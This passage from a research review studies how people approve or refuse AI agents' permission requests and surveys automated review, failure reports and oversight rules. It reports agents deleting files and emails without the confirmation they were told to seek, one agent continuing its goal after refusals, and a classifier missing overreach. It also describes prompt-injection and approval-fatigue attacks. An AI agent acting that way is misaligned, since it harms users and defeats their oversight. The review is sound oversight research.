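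Most of the gain came from supplying more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence statement, a difference of half a request per person. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence statement probably helps, but these data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm.

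The consequence statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed from one file to another and then to a third. With so few cases, though, this result only hints at where the design fails.

Reviewers also have to trust that the statement is correct. Every statement in this experiment was correct, but a real system would have to work out the consequences by tracing where each file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, the tracing software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. If it failed to trace the invoice rows, the display could wrongly show that report.csv held only totals, which might reassure a reviewer more than no statement at all.

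Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which found that a display could help people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raise their false confidence. A test of consequence statements should therefore measure whether people open the evidence, as well as how quickly and confidently they decide.

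#### What happens when bad requests are rare

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use, so volunteers should have refused half of them. The earlier example had only two dangerous commands in 1,000. At the same refusal rates, reviewers using the best display would refuse about 1.5 of the dangerous commands and 141 harmless ones. At the median review time, they would spend about nine hours on the reviews, compared with four and a half hours with the short description.

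Reviewers would be unlikely to keep refusing so many harmless commands, and would probably raise their criterion for refusing, as people do in visual search. Suppose they raised it by one standard deviation and stayed equally good at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. They would then refuse only 2% of the harmless commands, but their catch rate would fall from 76% to about 38%. The size of that shift is an assumption, but the example shows how a display could do well in a test and much worse at work without becoming harder to read.

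### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Experiment and condition | Share of prompts that people ought to refuse | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one swapped command | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 60% |
| Yan, model screened first | 70% | 54% |
| Yan, wrote rules first | About 52% | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
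| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 50% | 76% |

The experiments differ most obviously in how rare the bad requests were. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones, while participants in the other experiments met several within minutes, which repeatedly reminded them that some requests should be refused. The 14% is probably so low largely because of this rarity, but rarity doesn't explain the differences within Yan's experiment, where the group with the smallest share of excess actions caught the most.

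Participants' tasks also differed between the experiments. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions about the assistant's actions, and the volunteers in the display experiment only reviewed requests. Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study, so a permission prompt may have seemed like an interruption to the real work. Similarly, Farronato and colleagues found that people dismissed cookie banners more often while browsing for their own purposes.

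Some bad actions are easier to recognise than others. Anyone can see that reading private messages goes beyond booking an airport ride, but many technical commands are harder to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused visible failures, but when the faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the mistake and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed it, and others found evidence of it but misread it. A dangerous command awaiting approval is more like a mistake that passes the checks, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

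The task can matter as much as the person or the tool. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people work with a computer-using agent on three tasks, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. In Yan's study, the people who judged every action refused the public post 79% of the time but the call to the airport only 12% of the time, using the same buttons on the same day.

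That last comparison also shows that the experiments measure different kinds of mistakes. Nobody wants an agent to run a clearly dangerous command, but a participant may welcome a call to confirm her flight even though she never asked for it. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures to block overreach are therefore decisions to accept an offer, and a clearer prompt wouldn't necessarily change them.

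The experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so we can't tell how many percentage points each cause contributes. For example, we can't conclude that a consequence statement would raise the catch rate of Anthropic's testers from 14% to 76%. To find out, researchers would have to plant rare dangerous commands in long coding sessions and show the statement to half of the testers.

### Has anyone tested pre-filling itself?

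In all three experiments, the agent chose an action and then asked the person to approve it. No group had to say what the agent should do before seeing its proposal. The experiments therefore measured how often people approve bad actions under various conditions, but not how many of those approvals happened because the answer was already filled in. No published experiment on AI agents seems to have isolated that effect, although two come fairly close.

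Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants picked the data that the assistant would need for a task, which is a kind of fresh question. They also decided whether to let it share particular items, some of which the task didn't require. They agreed to share these unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they had wrongly picked them as needed, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly left them out.

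The 38% is suggestive, since these people had answered correctly without a prompt and then approved a request that contradicted their answer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign some people to see requests and others to answer only fresh questions. Participants may have reconsidered and decided the item would be useful, or they may not have minded sharing it.

The other experiment had a control group, but it tested the effect of asking questions beforehand. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

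People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged and spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 39% and 81 seconds for people who hadn't. Those who had answered questions named the broken requirement in 23% of cases when the mistake was close to something the assistant had asked about, and in 37% when it was in a part of the plan that no question had covered.

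This complicates the case for fresh questions. If the dog owner tells the assistant her new address and then sees it correctly in the order, she may assume that the rest of the delivery is right too. She could then overlook a delivery date on which she had said she would be away. The fresh question would have corrected the address but made her less attentive to the date.

However, carelessness doesn't explain all of the extra acceptance, because people who had answered the assistant's questions had fewer reasons to ask for changes. The assistant followed their preferences but picked options at random for the others. When Zheng and colleagues looked at only the paragraph containing the mistake, they found that people left it unchanged 66% of the time after questions and 57% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

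An experiment on pre-filling would give people the same goal and facts, then randomly assign the form of the question. For a file clean-up, one group would see "Which folder should I delete?" with a list of folders, and the other would see "Delete the folder 'old-builds'?" with the same list. The agent's suggestion would be wrong in a known share of cases, and the researchers would count how often each group deleted the wrong folder. If 2% of fresh answers were wrong, they would need roughly 2,300 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that pre-filling had halved the error rate. They would also have to repeat the test with different shares of wrong suggestions to find the break-even point, where both forms of the question lead to the same error rate.

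## What deployed AI agents show: logs, interviews and failure reports

Product logs seldom show which approvals were mistakes, but they record people working on their own projects, with their own files at risk.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. In the August post, Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

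An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random, without reading any, also approves 97% but catches only about one harmful request.

An approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that people refuse. If people refuse 3% of all requests and a share *b* of requests is harmful, the catch rate can't be more than 3% divided by *b*. If a tenth of the requests were harmful, it would be 30% at most. If only two in 1,000 were harmful, any catch rate from zero to 100% would be possible. Even if people caught both, 28 of their 30 refusals per 1,000 requests would have been of harmless requests, so most refusals would have had nothing to do with danger. Users may have wanted the agent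 to do the job another way.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of users probably changed too, because people who disliked the prompts could switch to auto mode.

Claude Code can also show a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission prompts. That may well be true, but a plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough reason to reject all of it. If each step had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39) without examining each step any more closely than a permission prompt.

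People may also reject plans for different reasons than they reject permission prompts. A developer can usually tell whether a plan is what she had in mind, even if she can't tell whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic could test whether plans get more scrutiny by planting the same bad step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others.

### Prompts that users have switched off

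Approval counts leave out every request that no longer triggers a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed all shell commands, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. The Python rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

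The 5% and 43% may be shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be 48% or about 24%. Either way, the share with any such rule grew by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to use because it combines users who stopped repeated questions about "npm test" with users who switched off every prompt.

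These settings are better evidence of annoyance than the approval rate is, since writing a rule takes some effort. Turning off prompts can be sensible, for example when the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project. But with these settings, a session under "manual approval" can include many actions that nobody reviewed.

### Why practitioners say they approve

Logs don't record users' reasons, so for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

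The interviewees gave different reasons for approving requests with little checking. One said that having to approve something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A third often approved without much thought because of a deadline. The second account sounds like habituation or learned trust, while the others are closer to a decision that checking isn't worth the time.

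The survey suggests that people ration their attention. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
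| They take more care over unexpected requests | 63.6% |

That works only as long as harmful requests don't look routine.

Respondents probably overstated how careful they are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through online communities and professional contacts, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

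A user who refuses an agent's requests may rule out particular actions but leave the agent free to pursue the same goal. This happened to one interviewee, who refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some permission systems use past decisions to predict what a user would allow. If the user made those decisions in a rush, the system would record hurried approvals as considered preferences. Unlike an outdated home address, which was correct when the user entered it, a preference learned from hurried clicks may never have been accurate.

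### Public reports of damaged files

Failure reports start with a harm and trace its causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to people's files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness that could lead to one.

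The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its output. Many of the reported failures had several causes. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168. The program around the model contributed to 218, for instance by blocking one deletion command but not another with the same effect. User review contributed to 105.

Of the 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, typically because the user had turned the prompts off, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of careless clicks. The other label, applied to 31 reports, was for prompts that didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. At least six reports had both problems. No separate label covered users who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading it, and people may also be reluctant to post about doing that.

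Even a short prompt can be uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In another report, a user wanted to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). Anyone reviewing the command would have seen the name they expected, but the agent hadn't marked the tilde as part of a name, so the computer treated it as shorthand for the user's home directory and deleted that instead.

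Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired. In cases with enough information to tell, users noticed the harm immediately in 83%, found out later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The cases where users remained unaware are known only because security researchers wrote about them. The 8% figure must be too low for agents in general, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

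Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the sessions that went well weren't counted. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, more than any other product, but that may only mean that more people use it or that its users complain in public more often.

### A confirmation that never appeared

Agents sometimes act without asking for confirmation, even when told to ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that manages inboxes and calendars, and told it to confirm before acting. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that this had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

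Ahmed says the inbox was deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete emails. According to the database entry, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once, and a sentence from early on may be lost. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in 28 of their reports. In at most 38 others, the model still had the instruction but did not follow it.

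Yue never got a prompt, so approval fatigue was not a cause. Her instruction was only text that the model had to keep and follow. A deny or ask rule enforced by the surrounding program would still have applied after the conversation was shortened.

### Automated review in the user's place

Anthropic has responded to unread prompts by sending fewer of them. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic updated its announcement of the change to say that most other Claude apps would do the same on those plans a week later.

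In its March account, Anthropic reported testing the classifier behind auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of them, about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

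The classifier also has the trade-off between misses and false alarms that people have in visual search. Its quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as destructive but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Approval by human reviewers is also unreliable, because they approve things they haven't examined.

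The classifier also can't identify values that the agent inferred. To keep the agent's arguments from influencing the decision, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or search results. If an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

#### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the two kinds of review in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole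 company.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This result is useful because it concerns real harm rather than planted commands. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, or why. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flagged all 63 in each mode, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also triggered it, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally harmful. If the system was instead less likely to flag auto mode sessions, the true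 gap would be wider than the published one.

Users also chose their own mode. Early adopters of auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have given the agent longer and riskier jobs, so it's hard to guess which way this would bias the result.

Broad standing rules also complicate the comparison. They apply in manual mode, but auto mode suspends any rule that would allow arbitrary code. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that the rules allowed without anyone seeing them. If so, part of auto mode's advantage would come from suspending those rules rather than from judging commands better than a person would.

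The grading is also open to doubt. Anthropic doesn't report whether people checked the model's grades or whether the model could tell which mode a session had used. The model might also have graded a risky database change as unrequested harm because the agent suggested it, even if the developer fully understood the risk and approved it.

The August launch would have been a good opportunity for a proper trial. Anthropic could have moved a random half of accounts to auto mode, then graded a random sample of sessions from both halves without telling the grader which half each session came from.

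### The dispute over who should review

Hardly anyone in this debate defends constant approval prompts. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, worries mainly about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it.

Those claims rest on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 hidden attacks 10 times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off (about two attempts in 2,160, if that average covers the same three models), so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

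The same evaluation also tested automated review in a rival product, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automated reviewer. An automated reviewer can therefore block most, though not all, of the attacks that get past a model. No human reviewers took part, so the test can't show whether people would have done better.

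Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so a careful person might well approve it too. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage from any reviewer's mistakes.

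Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to redesign oversight around the limits of human attention. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

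The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those will make people even less careful. This danger is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it happening.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which amounts to a fresh question. Employers could also rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors, giving a break or retraining to anyone who misses them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results. Many of these remedies also require an employer with staff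 to rotate, so they don't help an individual using an agent to order dog food.

The paper is a position paper, so it doesn't test the package it recommends. Some of its evidence is also indirect. For instance, it cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but we can infer little from that about whether an engineer will spot a bad command.

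Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan in progress. The difference is real, but browser records give the objection some support, since they show that people still turned back from most malware warnings after years of exposure.

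Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues favour automated checks and want to keep human attention for decisions that need it. They differ from Anthropic mainly on what happens to those decisions. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to step in when the session is going badly, perhaps after hours of not following it, and will do poorly if Bainbridge's argument is right.

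Reviewing every command didn't keep Anthropic's 1,053 testers alert, and a prompt that appears once a week may stand out more. An experiment could test this by showing the same dangerous request to people who had been reviewing every command and to people who had been using auto mode until it asked them to review this one.

Attackers might also try to wear reviewers down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but an attacker who finds one command that gets past it can use that command against every customer.

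Zhong and colleagues propose moving the human check to the end. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts her only for sensitive steps such as reading a secret key, since nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. She would have to spot the damage, but she could see which files had changed instead of guessing what a command would do.

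### What developers' guidelines and EU law ask for

Before proposing an action, an agent has to choose whether to ask the user for a missing detail, assume one, or read one back for the user to confirm. The companies' published guidelines for their models cover this choice in general terms.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company expects a model working as an agent to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). A shopping assistant could therefore pick the delivery slot, but it should probably check a guessed address with the user.

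A remembered address is an awkward case because it looks like a fact about the user rather than an assumption. Neither passage distinguishes a value she has just supplied from one the assistant saved last year, so a model could follow both passages and still send the parcel to 12 Mill Lane.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions new guidance on false or unsupported premises, but nothing about remembered values. An outdated remembered address is a kind of false premise, but an assistant can only challenge it if it has some reason for doubt, and its records may not show that the user has moved.

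*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, generally favours good judgment over fixed rules, except when mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, the model would always have to ask for confirmation before an irreversible deletion, but could use its judgment about reusing a saved address. These principles don't specify how old a saved value can be before the model should check it.

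The constitution also puts a high priority on not undermining human oversight, and gives the example of a person telling Claude to stop an action. This protects a person's ability to say "no", but doesn't make her more likely to notice when she should. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, which is a reason to enforce important confirmations in software as well.

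Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring but would usually exclude a shopping assistant. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, and override or disregard its output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

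Article 14 describes automation bias as over-reliance on a system's output. An address that the system inferred would clearly count as output, but it is less clear whether one copied from the user's own profile would, and the article has no special rule for that case. There is also no equivalent of the *Planet49* ruling that an unchanged pre-ticked box isn't consent, so a reviewer who leaves a pre-filled value unchanged may still count as having checked it.

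Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks list what overseers should be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can. An employer could teach every reviewer about automation bias and still not know how many wrong values those reviewers approve.
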